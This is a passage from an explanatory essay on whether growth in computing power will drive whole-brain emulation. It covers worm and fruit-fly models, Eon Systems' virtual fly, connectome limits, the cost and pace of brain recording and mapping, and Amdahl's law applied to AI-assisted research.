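Even an unrealistic model can be a good test of software. Feng and colleagues found that the average message between parts of their simulation contained 357 bytes, while supercomputer networks work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. They bundled small messages and used the delay between a spike and its arrival to send some of them early. The whole program then ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication methods. If computing power doubles every two years, a 3.6-fold gain equals nearly four years of hardware growth. Golosio and colleagues cut the time to build a model of 32 areas of the macaque cortex from 686 seconds to 56. Such problems appear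 only on large machines, and the solutions will still work when better data are available for the model.

The runs have also shown that an existing machine can simulate 86 billion point neurons with fixed synapses for a few seconds of activity, which was an open question in 2005. Hardware still prevents long simulations, because at 119 times slower than real time, one day of brain activity takes four months of computing.

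Arkhipov likewise told GeekWire that the Fugaku result concerns "technical feasibility" and that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. He thinks biological realism will take much more experimental data and much more work on the models.

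## What holds brain simulation back when computing is plentiful?

Small animals offer a test of how much computing power matters, because cheap computers have long been powerful enough to simulate their brains. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 very simple neurons. That looks generous, since he also assumes that each neuron needs at least a million operations per second. But simulating the worm *C. elegans* as 300 point neurons and 6,200 synapses, all updated every 0.1 milliseconds, takes only about 3 × 10^8 operations per second, which an ordinary desktop computer could manage by about 2000. Nobody has finished simulating the worm, although someone should have done so a generation ago if computing power determined the pace of progress.

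### The worm

In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome, the first of any animal. They traced about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. If computing power has doubled every two years in the 40 years since, it has grown about a millionfold. Other teams have added about ten more worm connectomes in that time, but the best models of the worm still reproduce little more than basic movement.

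OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, connects a worm's simulated nervous system to a simulated body that can crawl. Electrode recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed many parameters from related channels in other animals. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run from the neurons to the body but not back.

BAAIWorm, released in 2024, closes that loop. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons as compartment models with 14 types of ion channel, and its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. The team checked five neurons against electrode recordings and assigned parameters to the rest by functional group. It then adjusted the synapses until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together roughly as it does in real worms. The model's correlations are still typically off by about 0.28 on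 a scale from −1 to 1 (a mean squared error of 0.076). Because the team tuned the model to match this activity, the match is weak evidence that the model captures the mechanisms that produce it in real worms.

Neither model learns, though real worms remember which smells came with food. Worms also make over 300 neuropeptides, short protein chains that neurons release as signals, but no worm simulation includes them.

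The recordings needed to do better don't exist. According to Schons, the most anyone has recorded is about half the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, in worms held still, and under a third in worms that can move. Zanichelli and colleagues give a higher figure for moving worms, citing recordings of about 150 neurons in each of some 60 animals, for 16 minutes each. The microscope took 1.7 images a second, which is too slow to follow fast signals.

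Defenders of brain emulation reply that the worm is an unfair test. Schons points out that its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and that its body twists into shapes no current tracking software can follow. Money has also been short, and most grants pay for narrow questions about one gene or one neuron. The data that modellers need are scattered across laboratories in different formats. In 2021 Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for years, called for a dedicated institute. In 2023 another group proposed stimulating every neuron in turn to see how each responds, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

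This is a good answer to anyone who treats the worm as proof that emulation can't work. But it doesn't support the argument from computing growth, because it attributes the delay to a lack of recordings and laboratories.

### The fruit fly

Researchers have got further with the fruit fly, using a much cruder model. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, the source of the sugar test mentioned earlier, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons with the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used software to predict from electron microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets. They gave all neurons the same electrical properties, taken from earlier studies. The one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage, is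 also the same everywhere.

To test the model, the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's real wiring.

The team also tested the model against living flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, while predicting no extension every time would have been right for 87%. Of all 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding this experiment.

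The model predicted that one little-studied group of taste neurons would suppress feeding in flies, except when the sugar was strong. Experiments confirmed both predictions, although researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food.

In Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain, no neuron fires unless something drives it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing, so the model can't represent a circuit that works by lifting inhibition. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why it missed the cell type Phantom, which makes real flies extend the proboscis. Another cell type, Usnea, probably acts through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model also leaves out gap junctions and hunger, and its synapses never change. Shiu and colleagues consider its absolute firing rates unlikely to be accurate.

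Their map covered the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns the brain's commands into leg movements. A newer map, which Januszewski and Jain presented in the Google post *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (September 2026), covers both. Janelia Research Campus's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as the first finished connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It contains about 166,000 neurons, about 33,000 of them in the nerve cord. Modellers can now trace a path within a single animal from the eye to the neurons that move a leg, but they still have to find out what the cells along that path do.

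### Eon Systems' simulated fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. "We've uploaded a fruit fly", the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote online.

The company explained the method a few days later in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of them steer, one sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding. Controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies turn these commands into leg movements. The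 movement changes what the body senses, and the cycle repeats.

Eon Systems acknowledged that it had chosen by hand how strongly a neuron's firing should affect the body, and that the visual activity on display was "decorative", with little influence on behaviour. The demonstration is still useful engineering because it shows that a brain model built from a connectome can run in a loop with a simulated body and select a suitable behaviour from a short list.

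Critics objected to the word "uploaded". According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video, because the body model could already walk and groom. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, adds in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that such a body can hide a brain model's mistakes by turning badly timed signals into a normal step. It wants modellers to compare the activity inside the model with that of a living fly. Mindplex reports in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that even Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had warned the company against declaring an upload without very good evidence.

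Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a virtual fly walk by attaching a simulated worm nervous system to its body and training an artificial network to translate between the two. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network joined to the body in this way might do the same. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, conceded that the company's fly is not "a full blown copy".

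Brunton's team didn't test whether the fly would still walk with a random or shuffled connectome in place of the worm's, an omission questioned in the reviews published with *The digital sphinx*. One reviewer notes that worms move in waves, so their wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. The team also didn't copy Eon's method, which Eon had not published in full. The experiment still shows that a walking body is poor evidence for the brain model behind it. The best evidence for Eon's brain model remains the shuffling test and the live-fly experiments of 2024, neither of which used a simulated body.

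### Why a connectome doesn't fix a model

Besides the wiring, a simulation needs rules for what happens when a signal arrives, and electron microscopes reveal little about those.

| What a simulation needs | Does a connectome supply it? |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Yes |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Partly: software infers it from the images |
| How strongly a synapse acts | Only a hint, from the number and size of contacts |
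| Gap junctions | Often incomplete |
| Each neuron's ion channels | No |
| Neuropeptides and the receptors that detect them | No |
| How synapses change with experience | No |

In an experiment on worms, researchers activated neurons one at a time with light, watched the others respond, and measured the signals between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread outside synapses.

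Modellers can try to work out the missing values from recordings, by adjusting the parameters until the model's activity matches the animal's. The trouble is that many settings may match equally well. Suppose neurons A and B both send signals to C, with strengths w_A and w_B. The input to C is

w_A × a(t) + w_B × b(t),

where a(t) and b(t) are the activities of A and B. If A and B always fire together, a(t) equals b(t) and the input is (w_A + w_B) × a(t). A recording can then reveal only the sum. Strengths of 1 and 3 fit exactly as well as 2 and 2, however long the recording lasts and however fast the computer that analyses it. To separate them, someone has to silence A and see what C does.

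Real circuits have the same ambiguity. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated over 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of a circuit that drives a rhythm in the lobster's stomach. About 450,000 of them produced a realistic rhythm, some with very different synapse strengths. Computing power made this search possible but didn't narrow it to one answer. Averaging doesn't solve the problem either, because Jorge Golowasch and colleagues had found in 2002 that a neuron model built from the average settings of several working models may behave like none of them. This makes it harder to build simulations from measurements of different animals, as the field often has to do.

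Ambiguity matters less when all the models that fit the data also behave alike in new situations. The fly model's success suggests that for some short reflexes the exact connection strengths hardly matter. Knowing what a circuit is for can also narrow the choice of models. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained the network's 734 unknown parameters until it could detect motion. Its activity then matched many recordings from real flies. This approach works best for circuits whose job a modeller can specify, and few people could do that for most of a mouse's brain.

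### Learning rules

The least known parameters are those that govern learning. A fixed model needs the strength of each synapse at one moment, whereas a model that learns also needs a rule for changing it. One widely used rule depends on the timing of spikes. If an input arrives a time Δt before the receiving neuron fires, the synapse strengthens by

Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ),

where A sets the size of the change and τ is roughly 20 milliseconds. If the input arrives just after the spike, the synapse weakens instead. Experimenters found this pattern by pairing spikes artificially, often in slices of brain tissue or in cultured cells. Nobody knows how well it describes a living animal going about its day. It also leaves a lot out. Young zebrafish gradually stop fleeing from a harmless stimulus, and the long-lasting form of this habit requires the fish to make new proteins, which the formula doesn't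 mention.

Measuring a learning rule directly would require knowing the strength of the same synapse before and after an experience, and the activity in between. Mapping synapses with an electron microscope destroys the brain, so each animal can be mapped only once. Recordings in living animals are far too short to capture most learning. Zanichelli and colleagues find that even the longest cover less than a hundredth of an animal's life. One team did record from flies for 30 seconds in every five minutes over a week, and another imaged the same flies for up to 50 days, but such long studies usually follow only a few neurons.

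Small errors in a learning rule also build up. Suppose a rule wrongly strengthens a synapse by 1% an hour. After a 16-minute test the error is about a quarter of 1%, which no current recording would detect. After three days the synapse is twice as strong as it should be. Models with fixed synapses avoid this problem, which is one reason to build them, but they can't do what a brain does for longer than a few minutes.

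### A microprocessor with perfect data

Even complete data may not be enough to understand a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the 6502, a chip that engineers already understand and that powered early Apple and Atari machines. They ran it as a software replica that enthusiasts had reconstructed from photographs. They knew all its wiring and could record each of its roughly 3,500 transistors without error. For behaviour they used the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

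Researchers removed transistors from a simulated microprocessor one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. About 1,560 of the removals stopped all three games, and about as many had no effect. Some stopped only one game, because the missing transistor did an elementary job that only that game happened to need. A careless analyst might have called one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other methods found transistors whose activity tracked screen brightness, which was also misleading. None of the analyses revealed how the chip is organised into registers, an arithmetic unit and the circuits that control them.

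A processor is a harder test of these analyses than a brain, because it has few spare parts and breaks easily. Still, neither more data nor a faster computer would have made the analyses succeed.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" is more encouraging for emulation than it first appears, because its simulated chip did run Donkey Kong and other games. The chip's builders didn't need a theory of how the games worked, because they had the wiring and knew exactly how a transistor behaves. Brain modellers are beginning to get the wiring, but a fly has thousands of types of neuron, and researchers have worked out how only a small share of them behave.

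### Why computing did so much for AI

AI is the best counterexample to this argument. Neural networks were also only partly understood and had an enormous number of unknown parameters, yet they improved dramatically once computing became cheap. It is fair to ask why brain simulation wouldn't improve in the same way.

AI developers had a way to turn computation into ability. To train a language model, a program hides the next word of a text, lets the model guess it and measures the error E. It then changes every parameter w by a small step in the direction that reduces the error,

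w → w − η × ∂E/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this an enormous number of times. More computing pays for larger models and more steps, and developers can see at once whether the error has fallen.

Language models also had abundant data. People had already written the text and put it online, and copying it cost almost nothing. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. ZAPBench, one of the largest public recordings of a whole brain, covers about 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish for two hours, at about one image a second. That comes to about 5 × 10^8 measurements, 30,000 times fewer than the number of tokens used for Llama 3, and consecutive images of a brain differ much less than consecutive words.

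Language modeling and brain emulation also have different goals. Many parameter settings give a language model the same ability, which makes training easy because developers can use any of them. The same ambiguity makes brains hard to copy, because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own mechanisms, and a setting that gives the right output through a different mechanism is a failure.

Even in AI, progress didn't come from hardware alone. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a training text in parallel and so made much better use of the same chips than earlier language models had. Fast computers also help researchers find better algorithms, because they can try out many ideas and keep those that score well. Brain modellers could search in the same way if they had enough recordings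 to score their ideas against.

### Training models on brain recordings

Some researchers now train neural networks directly on brain activity, hoping to give brain simulation the kind of data and training method that AI had. The network learns to predict what the neurons will do next without a connectome, a model of ion channels or a theory of the circuit.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a test on worms by Simeon and colleagues, who combined recordings from 284 animals. Their networks could predict neural activity about 20 steps, or roughly 14 seconds, ahead. In the type of network that gained most from extra data, each doubling of the recordings cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, which is about five more doublings of the data. Computing power might double five times in ten years,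 but researchers would still have to record from about 8,000 more worms under a microscope.

Combining recordings from different animals may be harder in species whose neurons vary more between individuals. One team trained a network on two other fish before training it on the ZAPBench fish, and this did not improve its predictions. One failed attempt is weak evidence that recordings from different animals can't be combined, but if they can't, researchers will have to collect training data from each new brain they simulate.

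In November 2026 Stanford University announced the largest project of this kind, a plan to train a model of the human brain on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 volunteers, as The Transmitter reports in *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026). Private donors are funding it, and the team expects to collect data for five years. It will use powerful MRI scanners, which track blood oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head.

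About 140 hours of scanning per person is a lot. If such a model keeps improving with more data and training, faster computers will help it much as they helped AI. But the scans can't pick out individual neurons. A one-millimetre cube of human cortex holds tens of thousands of them, and a model could predict the cube's blood oxygen well without representing any of them correctly. In the terms used here, it would be a simulation of a brain and not an emulation, rather like the language model trained on a diary. It might still be very useful to a doctor who wants to know how a patient's brain activity differs from what the model predicts.

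## Are brain recording and mapping improving exponentially too, and does computing drive them?

Researchers' ability to record and map brains has grown exponentially for decades, but by most measures more slowly than computing. The number of neurons they can record with electrodes has doubled about every seven years. Since 2008, the data rate of the best recordings has doubled every two to three years, about as fast as the amount of computing a dollar buys. The cost of mapping fell slowly for most of its history and may now be falling quickly, mainly because AI has taken over work that people did by hand. If faster computers are speeding up brain research itself, the effect should be clearest in mapping.

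### Counting recorded neurons

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies going back to the 1950s and plotted how many neurons researchers had recorded at once. The number had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. They predicted that if that continued, physiologists would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) finds that this prediction largely came true. Laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons, many of them with Neuropixels, hair-thin silicon probes with thousands of electrodes.

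At that rate, the number of recorded neurons grows about 2.6-fold in a decade, while computing power with a two-year doubling time grows 32-fold. Over 50 years, the increases are roughly 110-fold and 33 million-fold.

Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) found in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* that the prediction had held up and that imaging of glowing neurons had grown even faster. Extrapolating, they expected that in two decades to a century, researchers might record every neuron in a mouse's brain at once.

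Estimates of how fast brain recording is improving depend heavily on how one fits the curve. The xcorr neuroscience blog's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) refitted Urai and colleagues' electrode data with a method that gives more weight to the largest recordings, and got a doubling time of 4.5 years. A second fit allowed the doubling time to shrink, as in Kurzweil's double exponential, and put it at 3.6 years by 2021. For imaging, the doubling time was just under two years. Stevenson then redid the electrode analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, although Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven years for the whole period. Progress in recording has probably sped up, but a few very large recent experiments strongly influence the fastest estimates.

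### Recording and computing since 2008

Neuron counts overstate how well imaging works, because the glow usually changes too slowly to reveal individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore multiply the number of neurons by the number of useful samples per second, which they cap at 200. By this measure, recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008.

| 2008–2025 | Growth | Doubling time |
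|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | about 10-fold | 5 years |
| Data rate of the best recordings | about 100-fold | 2.6 years |
| Computation per dollar, at the long-run rate for AI chips | about 110-fold | 2.5 years |
| Speed of the fastest supercomputer | about 1,700-fold | 1.6 years |

Recording has therefore improved at roughly the same rate as the computing power that a fixed budget buys, but more slowly than the largest machines. The hundredfold figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. If the true gain was 50-fold, the doubling time was three years.

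According to Schons, electrodes in the 1980s sampled perhaps five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 data points a second. Imaging today can sample a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million data points a second. He calls this a thousandfold gain, but his figures work out to a 20,000-fold gain, or a doubling every 2.8 years.

Recording all 70 million neurons of a mouse 200 times a second would produce 14 billion data points a second, 700 times as many as today's best recordings. Reaching that would take 25 years if recording rates double every 2.6 years, and 70 years if they double every 7.4. Recording a human brain the same way would produce 17.2 trillion data points a second, which would take about 50 years to reach at the faster pace and nearly 150 at the slower one.

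Recording more neurons also doesn't improve models proportionally. Stevenson and Kording tested how well a model could predict one neuron's spikes from the activity of the others recorded with it. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so each doubling added about the same amount. If that relationship holds, exponential growth in recording gives only steady improvement in prediction. But their recordings covered only a tiny fraction of each circuit, and they expected accuracy to level off once a recording included most of a neuron's inputs.

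### Why a living mammal's brain is hard to record

In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) examined the physical limits on recording neural activity in a mouse brain, which has 75 million neurons in 420 cubic millimetres. They assumed that capturing every spike would take one bit per neuron per millisecond, or nearly 100 gigabits a second for the whole brain. Since most neurons are silent most of the time, compression might reduce that rate by a factor of ten or more.

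Light can carry a lot of data, but brain tissue scatters it like fog. A photon of visible light travels only 25 to 200 micrometres on average before it changes direction. If that distance is 100 micrometres, the fraction of light that arrives unscattered from a depth d (in micrometres) is

e^(−d/100),

which is less than 1% from half a millimetre down and about 1 part in 22,000 from a full millimetre. Microscopes outside the brain can therefore record single neurons only near the surface. Young zebrafish are transparent, which is one reason researchers have recorded about 80% of a larva's brain.

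Electrodes can reach any depth, but they push tissue aside. Marblestone and colleagues assumed, as a first guess, that a brain can tolerate having 1% of its volume displaced. In a mouse brain, that is 4.2 cubic millimetres. A Neuropixels probe is 70 micrometres wide and 20 thick, so inserting it 5 millimetres deep displaces 0.007 cubic millimetres, and about 600 probes would fit within the limit. If each recorded 1,000 neurons, together they would record less than 1% of the neurons in the mouse's brain.

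Engineers could instead scatter tiny wireless sensors through the tissue, but these would produce heat. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain can take about 40 milliwatts of extra heat before it warms by 2 °C. At 100 gigabits a second, that leaves 0.4 trillionths of a joule to detect and transmit each bit. The most efficient supercomputer on the June 2026 TOP500 list uses 35 times that much energy for one arithmetic operation. A sensor's circuits can be much simpler than a processor's, but Marblestone and colleagues still thought the idea would need much more efficient microelectronics, so better chips would directly help recording here.

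These limits apply to particular methods, and a new method might avoid them. Kording (2011) argued in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* that molecular biology may advance even faster than computing. One proposal is to have each neuron write a record of its activity into a strand of DNA, which researchers would read later, so they would need neither wires nor light. But the enzymes that copy DNA work at irregular speeds, which would blur the timing of spikes. Nobody had made the method work in neurons when Marblestone and colleagues reviewed it.

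Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They suggest that researchers instead record and map small animals completely, learn how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine its behaviour, and apply those rules to maps of larger brains. Nobody knows whether this will work. If it does, progress will depend more on mapping, which has no comparable physical limit because researchers can slice, treat and photograph dead tissue for as long as they like.

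### The cost of mapping a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs roughly $100 per neuron. The cost fell 165-fold over about 39 years, halving every 5.3 years, far more slowly than computing improved.

However, this trend line is based on a few projects in different species, whose neurons differ greatly in size. According to Schons, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check the computer's tracing of a fly neuron, but may need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has long, heavily branched fibres. He estimates that checking a rodent neuron costs about $1,000, ten times the full cost of a zebrafish neuron.

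Schons calculates that a whole connectome would cost about $1 billion if the price per neuron fell to $10 for a mouse or one cent for a human. If the price starts at $1,000 and halves every 5.3 years, it would take 35 years to reach the mouse figure and 88 to reach the human one. Anyone who expects a mouse connectome soon is therefore assuming that the price will fall faster than it has in the past.

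Only small pieces of mouse and human brains have been densely mapped so far. The largest mouse piece is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, of which proofreaders had fully checked only 104 by the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

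### From $7 billion to $100 million

In *Scaling up connectomics* (2023), the British research charity Wellcome estimated that a complete mouse connectome would require running twenty electron microscopes for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Checking the results by hand would take about 100,000 person-years and cost another $7–21 billion.

Schons now thinks that about $100 million and five years would be enough. He bases this on three techniques.

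The first is expansion microscopy. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in diapers, which swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope can't separate points closer than about 200 nanometres, but in tissue enlarged twentyfold that corresponds to 10 nanometres in the original, fine enough to follow the thinnest fibres. Light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes. They can also detect coloured labels attached to particular proteins, such as receptors, which supplies some of the molecular information that a plain wiring map lacks. The drawback is that enlarging a mouse brain twentyfold in each direction increases its volume 8,000 times, to more than three litres.

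Protein barcodes make neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart. Payne (2024) explains in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* that the non-profit E11 Bio uses genetic methods to make each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins. With 18 markers, each present or absent, there are 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. If a program loses track of a fibre, it can look for a fragment with the same barcode further along. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so giving each its own code takes at least 27 markers, and more if the codes are random. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that barcodes improved tracing in a pilot study of a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Since cells have to be alive to make the proteins, the method would be hard to use on donated human brains.

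The third technique is AI tracing. Older programs often split one neuron into several pieces or merged two into one, and people had to find and fix the mistakes. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, divides the images into fragments, proposes ways to join them, and scores how much each result looks like a real neuron. It learned what real neurons look like from thousands of human-checked examples. According to Schons, it cuts the human work about 80-fold.

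We can check whether these claims add up to $100 million by applying them to Wellcome's estimate, using Payne's breakdown of the costs. Payne says light microscopes do the imaging for a tenth of the price, and more efficient software cuts the cost of computer tracing 10- to 100-fold.

| Step | Wellcome's estimate | With the new techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | $30 million |
| Aligning images and tracing by computer | $800 million | $8–80 million |
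| Checking by people | $7–21 billion | $90–260 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $130–370 million |

The total is somewhat above $100 million, which matches Schons's other figure of "low hundreds of millions" for a first mouse connectome. Lowering it to $100 million would require barcodes or better AI to remove more of the checking. The calculation also assumes that gains measured separately will combine. Google tested PATHFINDER on axons in a small sample of mouse cortex photographed with an electron microscope. In a whole brain, axons run much further, so a program has more chances to lose track of them.

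The starting cost is also uncertain. Wellcome's range works out to $100–300 per neuron, but at Schons's figure of $1,000, checking a mouse brain by hand would cost $70 billion, or nearly $900 million after an 80-fold improvement.

Results from 2026 are encouraging but inconclusive. In April, Google researchers described training their tracing AI on artificial neuron shapes generated by another AI. 4o4-ai's summary reports that this would save 157 person-years of checking for a whole mouse brain. That is a small fraction of Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years, but a larger share of the checking that would remain after using PATHFINDER. The Google announcement, *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026), still described whole mammal brains as "far out of reach". The year's largest finished map, the male fly connectome, has about one four-hundredth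 as many neurons as a mouse brain.

### How computing feeds back into brain research

Mapping is the best example of the self-feeding progress Kurzweil describes. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses corrections people made to earlier maps to train a program that corrects new ones. Each finished map therefore provides training data that reduces the manual correction needed for the next. Faster chips let researchers train larger tracing models and run them over more tissue.

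Computing also helps with storage. The raw images of a mouse brain fill about an exabyte (10^18 bytes), and Payne puts the cost of keeping them in the cloud at over $1 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, AI compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold. At that ratio, an exabyte would become about 8 petabytes. Computing helps with model fitting too, since newer simulators can adjust thousands of parameters at once, much as AI training does. An AI could also help plan experiments. When two models fit the existing data equally well, it could find which neuron to silence to best distinguish between them.

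Computing's link with recording is less direct. Neuropixels probes are made in the same kind of factories as computer chips, and xcorr attributes the rapid growth of imaging to phone cameras and telecommunications, which made good light sensors cheap. Recording therefore benefits from some of the same industries as computing, but faster computers alone do not let microscopes image deeper into the brain.

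### How much a partial speed-up is worth

Computer engineers have a formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster, known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose 30% of the work of building a brain simulation is computational, and that part becomes 1,000 times faster. The other 70% takes as long as before, so the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.7 + 0.0003), or about 1.4, and even infinitely fast computers would barely increase it.

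| Share of work that speeds up | That share becomes 10 times faster | That share becomes 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |

If only part of brain research is computational and the rest doesn't get faster, each doubling of computing power speeds up the research less than the one before. For example, if computers double in speed every two years and 30% of the work is computational, the whole job is 1.41 times as fast after ten years and 1.43 times as fast after twenty.

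The range of work AI can do matters much more. An AI that only traces neurons speeds up one step. If it can also fit models, write the software, plan experiments and operate laboratory robots, the share p rises, and the benefit grows faster the closer p gets to 100%. Raising p from 30% to 50% increases the speed-up from 1.4 to 2, while raising it from 95% to 99% increases the speed-up from 20 to 91. AI might therefore appear to do little for the field for years, then speed it up greatly once it can handle the last few slow steps. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so AI systems able to do research could also add far more labour than the field has ever had.

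The cost of mapping a mouse connectome shows how the bottleneck can shift from one step to another. Human checking makes up 86–95% of the $8–22 billion total in the cost table. Making checking 80 times cheaper, with nothing else changed, would cut the total only about 7- to 16-fold, to $1.2–1.4 billion. Imaging and computer tracing would then account for most of the cost, so a further 80-fold improvement in checking would save less than a fifth of what remained.

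Nobody has measured p for brain emulation as a whole, and it can change. If AI learns to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, researchers could skip many recordings. That would remove slow work rather than speed up the fast part, so researchers would have to apply the formula to a different list of tasks.

### Steps that AI can't easily hurry

Even if AI did all the thinking, people or machines would still have to process the tissue. Preparing a one-millimetre block for expansion microscopy takes several days, mostly spent waiting for polymers to set and labels to soak in. Laboratories can treat many blocks at once, but a human brain contains about 1.2 million.

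Imaging is slower still. In one demonstration of expansion microscopy at nearly the resolution of an electron microscope, researchers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 300 years to image a mouse brain and 900,000 years to image a human one. If engineers could give existing faster microscopes the same resolution, a human brain might take one microscope about 16,000 years, so finishing in one year would require about 16,000 microscopes.

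The next step is validation. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that forgets to label an important protein can't go back for it. It would be sensible to test the whole process on a mouse first, probably several times. Neurons grown in a dish to study learning rules also need one to three months to mature. Together, these steps would take at least about six months for the first human emulation, even with very capable AI and billions of dollars of equipment, and more than a year seems more likely. Schons similarly doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, because chemistry and physics limit the speed of many of them and much laboratory skill takes years of practice.

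But a year is very short compared with the four decades since the first worm connectome. If AI cut the remaining work from decades to a year or two, it would speed up brain simulation enormously. The minimum time the physical work takes is a good reason to doubt that emulations would appear within weeks of very capable AI, but it is only weak evidence against AI speeding up the field.

Much of the floor also reflects today's methods. AI could help design faster chemistry or microscopes, and a laboratory with enough money can run more machines in parallel. The time needed to watch an animal learn is harder to shorten. To check that a simulated mouse remembers a maze after three months, researchers need a real mouse that learned the maze three months ago. Testing a thousand mice at once doesn't shorten that wait, and researchers have to wait again if the model fails and the next version needs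 new data.

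## Does technology improve along smooth curves?

A forecaster who turns a doubling time into a date assumes that progress will keep following the same curve. Critics often object that technological progress isn't linear, which Kurzweil also believes, since he expects exponential growth. The objection counts against him only if it means that growth levels off, stalls for decades or comes in sudden jumps.

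### What "not linear" can mean

| Shape of progress | What happens | A forecast that extends an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | The quantity multiplies by the same factor every year | Comes out right |
| S-curve | Growth looks exponential, then slows near a ceiling | Expects the result too early |
| Stall | The quantity hardly changes for decades | Expects the result too early |
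| Jump | Many years' worth of progress arrives at once | Expects the result too late, if the jump comes after the forecast |

An S-curve is hard to recognise from its early part. In the commonest version, the logistic curve, a quantity N grows at the rate

dN/dt = k × N × (1 − N/L),

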